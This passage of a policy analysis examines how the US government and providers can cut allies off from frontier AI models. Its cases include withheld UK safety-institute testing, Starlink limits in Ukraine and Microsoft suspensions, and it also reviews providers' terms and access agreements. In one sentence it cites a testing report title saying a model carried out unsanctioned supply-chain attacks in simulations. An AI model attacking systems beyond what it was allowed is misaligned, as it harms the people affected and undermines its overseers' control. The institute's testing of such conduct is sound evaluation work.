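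Anthropic gave no public explanation, so people argued about whether it had made a one-off commercial decision or was following government policy. British officials reportedly feared that American companies were becoming protectionist to please the Trump administration. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thought Washington had come to see its lead in AI as a security asset, and predicted more such cases. The British government pointed out that its own institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The institute later confirmed in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) that it had tested the model before its public release.

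### The National Cyber Director's request

On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a British official confirmed this to Bloomberg the next day. Trump had met Prime Minister Andy Burnham in New York two days before the story appeared.

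A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The official said the United States went first because the companies were American, and that this was its standing policy for new frontier models. If so, the policy appears to have had little effect on Britain before September. The institute had tested Fable 5 before its release in June and GPT-6 Astra only weeks before the Politico report. American officials may have finished their own reviews early enough both times to leave time for the British ones. It seems at least as likely that the policy was new, or that officials had only recently begun to insist on it.

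Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to be complying. The company declined to comment, but its announcement of Mythos 5.1 had already said it was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and foreign partners "as quickly as possible". This suggests that the government had a say in who got access by 1 September. Nobody has published the date of the request, so Anthropic may have been following it then or anticipating it.

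In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) connects the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies released on 22 September. Anyone in Britain could presumably use these models once they were public, but the institute lost the chance to find problems beforehand, and perhaps access to versions without the safeguards. It lost more with Mythos 5.1, which had no public version without Fable's additional restrictions.

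### The reversal

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had changed its mind. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relays the newspaper's account that the institute had regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, lobbied privately. Politico had named only OpenAI and Anthropic, so the original request may have covered more companies than it first appeared.

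In June an American official had dismissed an exemption for Britain as "completely illogical". Narayan was asking for much less, only that a few government testers see a model its developer was about to release anyway. The administration may also have been growing more interested in safety generally. Two days before the Telegraph's story, Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). There is no sign that Britain offered Trump anything in return, and Narayan was about to give a speech arguing that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves, which was not a concession to him.

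The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the reversal. American developers can now, as Reuters describes it, give Britain early access without getting into trouble with the administration, though they still don't have to. It is unclear from the reports whether the US government must finish its own review first, which was the original point of the request.

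The institute has since tested at least one newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and published the results on 1 December in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra both broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. OpenAI must have cooperated, because the institute ran the tests with the models' cyber safeguards disabled. The institute has not made clear whether it had access to GPT-6.2 Astra before the public did.

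The institute's access to Anthropic's models is less certain. The company released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The institute's December results included only OpenAI models, though it said in the accompanying article, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), that it expected to test other developers' models. It may have tested Mythos 5.2 in some other way, but there is no good public evidence yet that the reversal restored the access it had to Anthropic's models before September.

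### How a request differs from an order

| | June order to Anthropic | September request about the institute |
|---|---|---|
| Text | A letter, which Bloomberg published after four days | None published |
| Penalty for refusing | Criminal and civil penalties | None known |
| Who lost access | All customers, including Americans | British government testers |
| End date | None; it applied until the department sent another letter | None known |
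| How it ended | A letter, after Anthropic changed Fable and made commitments | A reported change of mind, after British lobbying |
| How long it lasted | 18 days | At least 17 days, and probably about 40 |

A request suits a government that is unsure of its legal powers. The Commerce Department's order rested on a disputed reading of export law, but the National Cyber Director needed no legal theory to make a request. Because there was no text or legal claim, the institute had nothing to challenge in court.

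Requests are also easier to aim at foreigners. Hardly any American company suffered when the British testers had to wait, so the political consequences in Washington were probably much smaller than in June.

A supplier is in a weaker legal position, at least on paper, when it withholds access at a government's request than when it is ordered to, because force majeure usually covers an order but may not cover agreeing to a request. This made no difference to the institute, because its access was voluntary. It would matter if a British power company had a contract promising it each new version of Mythos on release. If Anthropic withheld one at the White House's request, it would have to argue that it would have been ordered to do so had it refused. After June that argument is believable, though a court might well reject it.

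Requests are better for allies in one respect, because a government can drop one without rewriting a rule or admitting a mistake. Anthropic had to make concessions before the department lifted its order, whereas Narayan seems to have needed only persuasion. But the request still lasted about as long as the order or longer, and India's unwritten instruction to its vaccine maker kept doses from COVAX for seven months. A government can also renew a request as quietly as it dropped it, and an ally might not find out until a model fails to arrive.

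### Should the home government go first?

The American official has a serious reason for going first. A model that is very good at finding software flaws helps whoever uses it first, and repairs take time. If the NSA and the companies that run American power grids get a model a few weeks early, they can fix the worst flaws before anyone can use the model against them. Each additional organisation with early access increases the risk that somebody could steal or misuse the model. A review of up to 30 days is also a short wait, and allies benefit from some of the repairs because much of their software comes from American companies.

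The argument is weaker when applied to the British institute. Sharing a model with a few government testers is different from releasing it, and testers look for the same problems that worry American officials. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said the institute had more overall capacity than its American counterpart. If he is right, making the institute wait could leave dangerous faults in a model that Americans will also use.

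Getting a model first also protects the United States only while its enemies lack a comparable one. In June Axios cited two security evaluations in which Chinese systems had caught up with the best American ones on cybersecurity, although British and American government tests later found the Chinese model Kimi K3 well behind. The closer Chinese models get, the more a delay hurts allied defenders without slowing the attackers that both they and the United States face.

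Some critics think Britain was wrong to rely on goodwill. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute that depends on developers to volunteer "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model there. But if that law conflicted with a request from Washington, a developer might launch late in Britain or not at all.

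## When the provider decides: Starlink in Ukraine and AI terms of service

On 14 October 2026, three days after the Telegraph reported that Washington had dropped its request about Britain's AI testers, Ukrainian soldiers found that their Starlink satellite internet had stopped working on fast-moving drones. This is probably the closest wartime parallel to what could happen to a hosted AI model. Elon Musk's SpaceX, a private American company, runs Starlink and can change it remotely, while the customer holds only the terminals.

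Ukraine uses two versions of SpaceX's satellite internet service. Starlink is the commercial version, sold around the world. Starshield is a military-grade version for governments that relies on the same satellites, and the Pentagon is its biggest customer. Much of the confusion about October comes from mixing up the two.

### Ten days in October

Meduza (2026) reported that soldiers lost the service on the morning of 14 October and that Ukraine's defence ministry declared it working again a day later. BNN Bloomberg's *Elon Musk says he cut back Starlink access in Ukraine* (2026), an Associated Press report, put the disruption at more than a week. Both are right, because the service came back in two stages. On 15 October the military receivers started working on moving objects again, but only at speeds of up to 160 km/h. Donald Trump then claimed that the restrictions were gone, but Ukrainian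 defence officials contradicted him in Euronews' *Starlink restrictions not lifted in Ukraine despite Trump's claims, defence officials say* (2026). President Volodymyr Zelensky confirmed on 24 October that speeds were back to normal. Fast-moving drones therefore lost the service completely for about a day, and the speed limit lasted about ten days.

The speed limit slowed the interceptor drones that shoot down Russian attack drones, and commanders reported losing drones and cancelled some operations.

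The people involved contradicted each other about who was responsible. The Straits Times published Reuters' main report as *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026), and Silverman (2026) collected several of the later statements in *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes*.

| Date | Who | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 14–15 October | Musk | The US government controls Starshield, so the military and ultimately the president decide any limits |
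| By 15 October | An anonymous White House source | The administration had nothing to do with it |
| 15 October | Two US officials and a Western official | The order came from inside the White House |
| 15 October | A senior US official | The president never made such a request |
| 18 October | Zelensky | The US government gave the instruction and SpaceX carried it out |
| 24 October | Musk | SpaceX restricted the civilian Starlink service; the government controlled Starshield |

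The senior official denied only that the president had made the request, and the White House did not answer when Reuters asked about other officials. In his statement of 24 October, Musk admitted only to restricting Starlink, though it was widely reported as an admission that he had caused the disruption. The Ukrainian military's main complaint was about Starshield.

The best-supported account is that someone in the White House told the Pentagon to have Starshield slowed. Three officials told Reuters this, and a senior Ukrainian official said Kyiv had heard the same from Washington. All the officials were anonymous, and the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita suggested that a software update might have been to blame. But neither SpaceX nor the government blamed a technical fault, though that would have been an easy and harmless explanation.

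If the order came from the White House, it was probably meant to win a concession from Ukraine. At a meeting in Miami on 9 October, Trump's envoys told Ukrainian officials that Washington was frustrated by Ukraine's continued strikes on Russian oil refineries, which Trump blamed for high fuel prices before the midterm elections. Other motives seem less likely, because there was no shortage of satellite capacity and nobody suggested that Ukraine might leak the technology. Leicht expected Washington to eventually use AI access as leverage in the same way.

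### Did Ukraine break the terms of service?

Musk claimed that Ukraine's military had violated Starlink's terms of service by using the civilian service for "offensive drone strikes to kill people", and that SpaceX had closed this "loophole". Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Zelensky, replied that such strikes were impossible. He said SpaceX had long limited drones on civilian Starlink to 70–90 km/h inside Ukraine, and that they did not work in Russia at all (ABC News, *Ukraine disputes Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms of service*, 2026). His argument applies most strongly to long-range strikes and doesn't rule out slow drones hitting targets near the front.

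Musk also described the terms more generously than they are written, saying they allowed "civilian or defensive use". The passage Silverman quotes from Starlink's website states that the service is not designed or intended for "offensive or defensive weaponry". Under that wording, even an interceptor drone protecting Kyiv is outside the intended use. A lawyer for Ukraine could answer that "not designed or intended" is a disclaimer about the product rather than a ban.

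SpaceX had known for years that Ukraine's army depended on its satellites. Musk wrote that the front line would "collapse immediately" without Starlink. A company that tolerates a use for years before enforcing its rules can choose a moment that suits it or its government. Even if Ukraine broke Starlink's terms, that would not explain the limits on Starshield, a service meant for military use.

This matters for AI because customers use a service differently in an emergency. AI companies' usage policies typically restrict work on weapons and cyberattacks. An allied defence ministry that uses a model to summarise documents in peacetime might want to use it in a war to help choose targets or break into an enemy's network. The provider could then suspend the ministry for violating its policy, without any government asking it to.

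### Poland pays

Poland has bought almost 30,000 Starlink terminals for Ukraine since 2022 and pays the subscriptions for many of them. Rzeczpospolita's *Starlinki dla Ukrainy. Polska zapłaciła za nie już pół miliarda zł* (2026) puts total spending at more than 480 million zloty by mid-October, and reports that the current contract, worth 143.3 million zloty, runs to the end of December 2026. Poland had not yet signed a contract for later years.

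On the first day of the disruption, Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, publicly asked Musk, "Are you playing politics with your products again?" He added that Musk's European customers were watching, according to Mukhina (2026), in *SpaceX restricts Starlink for Ukraine’s troops*. Sikorski had already threatened in August to reconsider Poland's payments for Starlink in Ukraine, which he put at $50 million a year, because SpaceX had left Polish users out of a roaming zone covering more than 30 countries. In an earlier argument, Musk had told Sikorski to be quiet when he suggested looking for other suppliers, according to *Польща може переглянути фінансування Starlink для України через «дискримінацію»* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Politico report.

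Poland's threat was weak. If Poland stopped paying, Ukrainians would lose their connections first, and SpaceX would lose only a small customer. Rzeczpospolita notes that no competitor offers anything as good. The newspaper also describes the Polish money as paying for civilian Starlink, so Poland's contract probably gave it no rights over Starshield.

### Contracts and remedies

Ukraine's access to Starshield rests on a contract with the US government, which in turn buys the service from SpaceX. This left Ukraine poorly placed to enforce anything, because SpaceX and the US government could each hold the other responsible. Secretary of State Marco Rubio placed responsibility on SpaceX when he said the United States had "nothing to do" with Starlink's decisions. Ukraine's contract does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it promised a particular speed or notice of changes.

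There is no sign that Ukraine or Poland made a legal claim. Ukrainian officials called the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon, and Zelensky later thanked Congress, the media and Trump for their help. In November Ukraine's senior diplomat in Washington, Denys Sienik, said that neither the government nor SpaceX had ever explained what happened. According to The Straits Times' *Ukraine's Starshield contract with US expires next year, diplomat says* (2026), the contract ends in mid-2027 and Ukraine urgently wants to negotiate a new one. Ukraine, like Gavi with the Serum Institute, needed a new contract more than it needed compensation under the existing one.

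Nine senators from both parties asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate the Starlink disruption. He referred their questions to the Pentagon's policy office, which replied that the disruption was a contractual matter for the Air Force and the Space Force. ABC News' *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine* (2026) reports that he then declined to investigate, five days after service had returned to normal. Senior lawmakers have promised a broader inquiry into American aid to Ukraine.

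Political pressure may have helped restore the service, but diplomacy may have mattered as much. Russia agreed to resume talks with Washington and Kyiv three days before the speed limit ended, and the White House perhaps no longer saw much use in the restriction.

### Intelligence and satellite images

Washington had already put pressure on Ukraine by suspending a service in March 2025. After Trump and Zelensky quarrelled on camera in the Oval Office, the United States paused military aid and then intelligence sharing, as the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, confirmed on 5 March. On 7 March, the American satellite company Maxar said the government had suspended Ukrainian accounts in a federal programme that shares commercial satellite images with partners. The pause ended on 11 March, when Ukraine agreed to an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire.

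The Maxar suspension is especially similar to the AI case. The US government had paid for the images and given an ally accounts to view them, and it could switch off those accounts without affecting Maxar's other customers. An ally that gets a frontier model through an American government programme could lose access in the same way. Its own contract might protect it better, although the June order against Anthropic overrode such contracts too.

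In October 2026 American officials privately threatened to stop telling Ukraine about Russian missile launches, according to Reuters. Trump said on 14 October that the United States was still sharing intelligence. Ukraine later reported gaps in the information it received about missile attacks, but it is unclear whether anyone in Washington caused them deliberately.

### Microsoft, an Indian refiner and a prosecutor's email

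In July 2025 the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which the Russian company Rosneft owns about 49 per cent. Microsoft then blocked Nayara's staff from their email and from Teams, its program for meetings and messages. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, arguing that it had paid for its licences in full and that neither American nor Indian law required Microsoft to suspend service. Microsoft restored the services within days, before the court ruled.

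Neither Microsoft's home government nor Nayara's had asked for the cut-off. Microsoft was apparently cautious about the law of a third jurisdiction where it does a lot of business. Its quick reversal suggests that it had more choice than it first thought, and that a lawsuit can work fast against a provider with substantial business in the customer's country. The Commission waited almost eight weeks for a judgment against AstraZeneca, but Microsoft, unlike AstraZeneca, had no shortage to manage and could restore Nayara's accounts immediately.

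The other case concerns Karim Khan, prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The Trump administration sanctioned him in February 2025, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court.

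Both versions can be true, since the court could have kept its service while one official lost his account. Microsoft said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's "disconnection", but did not make clear who disconnected him. Later that year the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source alternative. The court could switch because word processors and email have usable substitutes, but a user of the best AI model would lose more by switching.

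### What the AI companies' terms allow

The AI companies' standard terms give them more freedom than most vaccine manufacturers had. Anthropic's suspension clause, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, lets the company suspend service if the law prohibits providing it or if continuing "would result in a material increase in the cost". Anthropic accepts no liability for losses from a suspension. It promises reasonable efforts to give notice and resume service, but no minimum notice period.

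The legal ground plainly covers an order like the one in June but is a poor fit for an informal request. For such a request, Anthropic could often rely on another ground. It could cite cost if a chip shortage made computing much more expensive, or a supplier's decision if the government pressured one of its cloud suppliers.

Customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain sign with Anthropic's Irish company instead of its American one. This gives them a European company to sue, though the Irish subsidiary probably could not restore access to a model if its parent or the US government objected.

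The other companies' terms are broadly similar. In 2025, Google's cloud terms allowed it to suspend service immediately if it reasonably believed that the law required it, and said it would explain why if the customer asked, unless the law forbade that. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have generally capped their liability at about what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. A hospital that spends $100,000 a year on a model could therefore recover at most about $100,000, even if losing the model forced it to cancel thousands of appointments. In the AstraZeneca case, by contrast, the judge set a penalty of more than three times the price of each late dose.

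Export clauses mostly protect the provider. They require the customer to obey American export law and keep the service away from banned countries and people. They do not normally require the provider to apply for a licence for the customer, or to challenge an order requiring one. Microsoft has made Europe a separate promise about challenging orders in court.

A customer also has little protection against a weaker model. Under the business agreement OpenAI was using in June 2025, the company could update its services periodically, but had to email the customer if an update "materially reduces" what the services can do. The customer then had five business days from the notice to respond. A new safety filter that blocked much of a hospital's work might require such a notice, but adding it would not have broken the contract.

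Providers routinely retire models. As of 2025, Anthropic and Microsoft promised at least 60 days' notice before withdrawing a generally available model. That may be long enough to move a chatbot to a newer model, but could be too short for a medical system that needs fresh approval. The standard terms also do not entitle a customer to the provider's next model.

Guaranteed capacity is the closest equivalent to a priority clause in a vaccine contract. Microsoft and Google sell reserved computing capacity for AI models, much as OpenAI does through Scale Tier. But Microsoft warns in its documentation that having a quota does not guarantee that capacity will be available when the customer tries to use it. If downtime exceeds the limit Microsoft promises, customers usually get a credit against future bills. Microsoft's standard service agreement excludes downtime caused by war or government action,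 the emergencies an ally would most want it to cover.

A large customer can negotiate better terms, and governments often do. But the government versions of these products are mostly for American institutions. Anthropic built Claude Gov for US national security agencies, and Microsoft restricts Azure Government to American public bodies and their contractors. An allied ministry normally starts from the same enterprise contract as a private company.

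### Providers' reasons to keep serving allies

AI companies have good commercial reasons to keep allied customers connected. Microsoft earns about half of its revenue outside the United States, and Anthropic said in September 2025 that nearly 80 per cent of consumer use of Claude came from abroad. A provider that cut off German hospitals to save computing power would frighten other foreign customers. It would also have trouble selling to them again, since businesses build their software around a model expecting it to remain available.

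The home government can still outweigh all of this. The Pentagon has spent billions of dollars on Starlink and Starshield, compared with Poland's $50 million a year, so SpaceX had much more to lose by upsetting the US government than by upsetting Poland. A government can also threaten a company with penalties, which foreign customers can't easily match. Anthropic disagreed with the June order but obeyed it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*.

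Reputation seems to be a slow check on providers. SpaceX was widely criticized in October, and Musk cared enough to boast that it had done more for Ukraine than any other private company. But within two weeks of regaining full-speed service, Ukraine was asking to renew its Starshield contract because it had no alternative.

Competition protects AI customers better than it protected Ukraine. Several companies make frontier models, and when ENISA had to wait for Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI gave it a rival model within about a week of release. A provider that mistreated an ally for its own reasons could quickly lose the ally's business. Competition protects allies much less against the US government, since the companies they would turn to are mostly American and would face the same order or request. It may also fail to protect them in a general shortage of computing power, when competitors might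 have no capacity left to sell.

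## What current AI access agreements promise

Since early 2025, allied governments have signed AI agreements with American companies and the US government. None of the published texts obliges anyone to keep a model running for an ally. Some of the underlying contracts are secret and may offer allies stronger guarantees.

| Agreement | Legal force | What it supplies | Notice and remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
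| UK–Anthropic memorandum, February 2025 | Not binding | Research with the AI Security Institute, help with public services | None |
| UK–OpenAI memorandum, July 2025 | Not binding | Possible work on public services, data centres and model risks | None |
| UK–Google DeepMind memorandum, December 2025 | Not binding | Priority access to AI tools for British scientists | Runs for 36 months; no legal remedy |
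| US–UK Technology Prosperity Deal, September 2025 | Not binding | Joint research, computing for researchers | 180 days' notice by default; no remedy |
| OpenAI's country partnerships, from 2025 | Varies; most contracts are unpublished | Data centres, versions of ChatGPT | None published |
| American AI Exports Program, July 2025 | Gives foreign customers no published rights | Faster licensing and credit for American exporters | None for foreign customers |
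| Pax Silica Declaration, from December 2025 | Political declaration | An effort to give trusted partners access | None |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Political declaration | Five working groups | None |
| OpenAI's supply to NATO, announced November 2026 | Contract unpublished | Cybersecurity models | None published |

### Britain's memoranda with three developers

A memorandum of understanding records what two sides intend to do, usually without making it enforceable. In the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the UK government and Anthropic agreed to keep studying the capabilities and risks of AI systems together through the AI Security Institute. They also listed "securing the supply chain for advanced AI" among the subjects to explore. About eighteen months later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute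 test it first. Britain could complain that this violated the spirit of the memorandum, but it had no legal claim.

OpenAI committed to even less. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) says the collaboration "may include" an information-sharing programme with the institute, projects in justice and defence, and a role for OpenAI in Britain's AI Growth Zones, areas meant for data centres.

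The Google DeepMind memorandum sounds more promising because it gives British scientists priority access to the company's AI tools (Claridge, *UK Government partners with Google on AI deal*, 2025). It lasts 36 months (MLex, *Google DeepMind, UK govt sign agreement on AI opportunities and security*, 2025). But this priority is for research, so it would do little for a hospital in an emergency. A UK government press release (2025) also describes the memorandum as voluntary, with no financial commitments.

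These memoranda probably contain few guarantees largely because Britain committed no money. Vaccine makers gave Britain delivery terms in return for large orders. Here, Britain did not commit to buying anything and remained free to choose other suppliers, so the developers had little reason to guarantee anything in return.

Binding contracts can follow these agreements. Britain's technology department later chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website. The assistant will start by helping people find work. If Anthropic withdrew the model, the department's rights would depend on the contract for that project.

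The memorandum that the Australian Government (2026) signed with Anthropic on 1 April is a statement of intent. It is "not intended to have legal effect" and commits neither side to future arrangements. Ten weeks later, Australians lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, along with everyone else.

### The US–UK technology deal

The American and British governments signed their Technology Prosperity Deal, which covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology, on 18 September 2025. According to the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, the two countries intend to run joint research programmes, help researchers get computing power and promote exports of chips, data centres and models. They also intend to strengthen the partnership between the American government's AI testing centre and Britain's AI Security Institute. A year later,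 American officials asked developers to keep new models from the institute until the United States had tested them.

Either government can end the deal with 180 days' written notice, unless they agree on another end date. The notice period is ten times as long as the June cut-off, but it covers only cooperation between the two governments, and no AI company is a party to the deal. Cooperation is also subject to "applicable national legislation", which includes export control law, so the Commerce Department could have sent its June letter without giving Britain any notice.

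Washington can also stall the deal without ending it. The deal operates only "alongside substantive progress" on a wider trade agreement. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that the United States had suspended the deal out of frustration with Britain over trade matters such as food standards and the tax on digital services. Days earlier, the UK government had credited the deal with helping to secure more than £24 billion of private investment in November alone. It is unclear whether work under the deal has fully resumed.

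### The exports programme and Pax Silica

President Trump created the American AI Exports Program in July 2025 to sell allies ready-made packages of chips, models and software. According to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, the American companies chosen for the programme get faster review of export licences, priority for federal credit, and help from officials in dealing with foreign governments. Faster review might shorten a cut-off for an ally whose supplier belongs to the programme, but it would not help if the government refused the licence.

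Applications to the programme were due on 30 June, the day the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, told Axios that the June order showed the strategy behind the programme was "no longer relevant" to the government's decision makers. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, thought the order might be a one-off, but expected exporters to prepare in case part of their package suddenly became unavailable.

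In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026), who was acting commerce secretary in 2013, compares the June order to Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance that year. President Obama reassured Americans that one surveillance programme did not apply to them, which alarmed people in other countries. Kerry argues that the leaks damaged American technology companies abroad for years, and that the order likewise treats allies as adversaries.

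The US government comes closest to promising access in the *Pax Silica Declaration*, the founding text of an American-led group on AI supply chains. The members say they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of technologies behind the AI economy. Elsewhere, they list frontier models among the technologies they want to work on together.

"Endeavor" is a weak commitment because the Pax Silica members defined neither that word nor "trusted partners", and named no one to settle disputes. By contrast, AstraZeneca's promise of best reasonable efforts had a definition that a court could apply. Kerry counted 24 governments in Pax Silica by 1 July. When the Commerce Department exempted its own "trusted partners" in late June, it included only American organisations.

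The United States and nine partners, including Britain, Australia, Japan and South Korea, signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that the signatories mentioned mutually beneficial access to new technologies, but most of the declaration is about protecting software, knowledge and other sensitive assets that could give hostile actors a military or intelligence advantage. A frontier model fits that description well, so the declaration could be used to support either an ally's request for a model or an American refusal.

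The declaration creates no treaty-like obligations, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), and leaves specific measures for later. There is also little sign of funding for model access. The State Department wants to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but the fund is for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of the money, if any, the government had spent.

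Allies might still negotiate a firmer promise in the working groups. The one on cooperation across the AI supply chain would be a reasonable place to try, because the members include countries whose factories American AI companies need. InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week. It is unclear whether they did.

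A week before the San Francisco meeting, nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a declaration in Paris (Dutch government, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The US government did not sign. The signatories want AI that is "widely available to all", but their commitments concern safety tests, incident reports and accountability. The developers promised to have ways to shut their models down, which is sensible if a model becomes dangerous, but they did not promise to keep models running for customers.

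### OpenAI's country partnerships and NATO

In May 2025 OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, which offers governments local data centres and versions of ChatGPT suited to their language and public services. The company said it would coordinate these projects with the US government. Its partnerships range from providing ChatGPT to Estonia's secondary schools to a planned one-gigawatt data centre complex in the United Arab Emirates, which needs export licences for its American chips. OpenAI's announcements do not mention compensation or advance notice if access is withdrawn.

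OpenAI's work for NATO is further along. On 17 November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* announced that the company was giving NATO's core institutions access to its advanced cybersecurity models through the alliance's communications agency. The access comes through OpenAI's Daybreak programme. NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) a month. *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (Zorz, 2026) reports that French, German, Polish and Ukrainian government bodies also have access to OpenAI's models. Poland's emergency response team used the models to help find six flaws in the operating system of a widely used brand of network equipment, and the manufacturer has fixed them.

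Neither account gives the terms of NATO's contract. NATO's staff come from 32 countries, so an order like the one in June would have forbidden OpenAI to serve most of them. The government also reportedly approves who joins Daybreak. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that Washington's power to choose which allies get such models was causing frustration before the July summit in Ankara, but that leaders did not plan to discuss it officially.

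NATO's best protection against losing access is probably that American forces also depend on its networks. NATO also has some choice of supplier. The head of its communications agency said that experience with OpenAI's models would help the agency "evaluate competing solutions", so it does not seem to have settled on one company for the long term.

### Microsoft's promise to go to court

Microsoft has made a firmer promise to Europe than any in these agreements. In April 2025 its president, Brad Smith, said the company would contest, in court if necessary, any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. Microsoft offered to write this commitment into its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission. A government with that clause could sue Microsoft if it complied with such an order without contesting it.

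But Microsoft would still have to obey the order unless a judge paused it. American courts can act within days in an emergency, though they are often reluctant to overrule the government on national security. In June, Legion LegalTech sued on the eleventh day of the cut-off, and there was no known ruling by the time the cut-off ended. If Anthropic had made the same promise as Microsoft, it would have had to sue sooner than Legion did, but the models might well have stayed off for just as long.

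Microsoft's promise also has two gaps. It concerns orders, so it may not apply if Microsoft agrees to an informal request. It also concerns Microsoft's cloud operations in Europe, so it may not cover an order to withdraw a single model, possibly one made by another company, which would leave those operations mostly intact.

Microsoft also said it would keep copies of its code in Switzerland for its European partners to use if it had to stop serving them. This is a form of escrow, in which someone stores code or weights for release if the supplier stops providing the service. A partner with its own data centres and trained staff might use the code to keep email and file storage going, but it could not run a frontier model without the weights.

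### Sovereign clouds and local weights

Kerry counts about 135 government-funded "sovereign AI" projects in 46 countries. Cloud companies use "sovereign" for several quite different products, and the differences matter most when the US government issues an order.

| Where the model runs | After an order to stop serving foreigners | What would stop it later |
|---|---|---|
| American company's ordinary data centre in Europe | Stops | – |
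| American-owned sovereign cloud with European staff | Probably stops | – |
| European-owned cloud using American software | Might continue, if the operator has the weights | Lack of updates or the loss of a licence |
| Closed model on the customer's isolated computers | Continues, with some legal risk | Expired keys, broken chips |
| Open-weight model on the customer's computers | Continues | Broken chips |

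AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Germany in January 2026. EU residents run it, and AWS says it could keep working if it lost contact with the rest of the world. That would help if someone cut an undersea cable, but less if the US government ordered a cutoff, because Amazon, an American company, owns the business.

Bleu in France and Delos Cloud in Germany are owned by domestic companies and run Microsoft's software in their own data centres. In September 2025, OpenAI and the German software company SAP, which owns Delos, announced a plan to offer OpenAI's models to Germany's public sector through Delos. SAP could keep the service running against OpenAI's wishes only if it had the models' weights and could use them without OpenAI's help, and the announcement did not make clear whether it would.

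The safest way to run a closed model is on air-gapped computers, which have no outside connection, so nobody in America can switch them off over the internet. Google sells its Gemini models in this form, and in November 2025 NATO's communications agency agreed to buy Google's air-gapped cloud for a training and analysis centre. The customer still needs to check that the system doesn't depend on a licence key that Google must renew, because the model would stop working if the key expired during a cut-off.

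American export rules can also apply to American technology after it has left the country. A later order might forbid Google to repair or update the machines, and might even forbid the customer to keep using them. A defence ministry in a war would probably use them anyway, but a bank with a New York branch might not risk American penalties.

The US government has the most control before a model's weights reach an ally. Lawyers disagreed in June about whether using a model remotely is an export, but sending its weights to another country clearly is. Holding the weights locally best protects an ally against an order to cut off access, but it is also the arrangement the government can most easily prevent. Each new version also requires another delivery, which the government could block. The developer may also refuse to send the weights for fear that someone will steal them.

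An open-weight model avoids nearly all of these problems, though it is likely to be weaker.

### A place in the American order book

The US Defense Department has Security of Supply Arrangements with more than fifteen partners, including Britain, Canada, Australia, Italy and Japan. These already let allied defence ministries request priority for their orders from American suppliers. If Britain's defence ministry has ordered a part from an American factory with a long backlog, for example, it can ask the Pentagon to support a priority rating for the order under the Defense Production Act. In return, the British ministry asks its own manufacturers to put urgent American orders first, usually under a voluntary code of conduct.

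These arrangements could probably cover computing, because the Act applies to services and an order for a fixed amount of inference capacity by a certain date is much like an order for parts. In a chip shortage, an allied ministry's DO-rated order would take priority over commercial orders, but not over the Pentagon's own rated orders. No ally is publicly known to have tried this for AI.

They would be much less useful for getting a particular model. A supplier with a rated order still needs any export licence the law requires. In June there was no queue, so a rating would not have helped.

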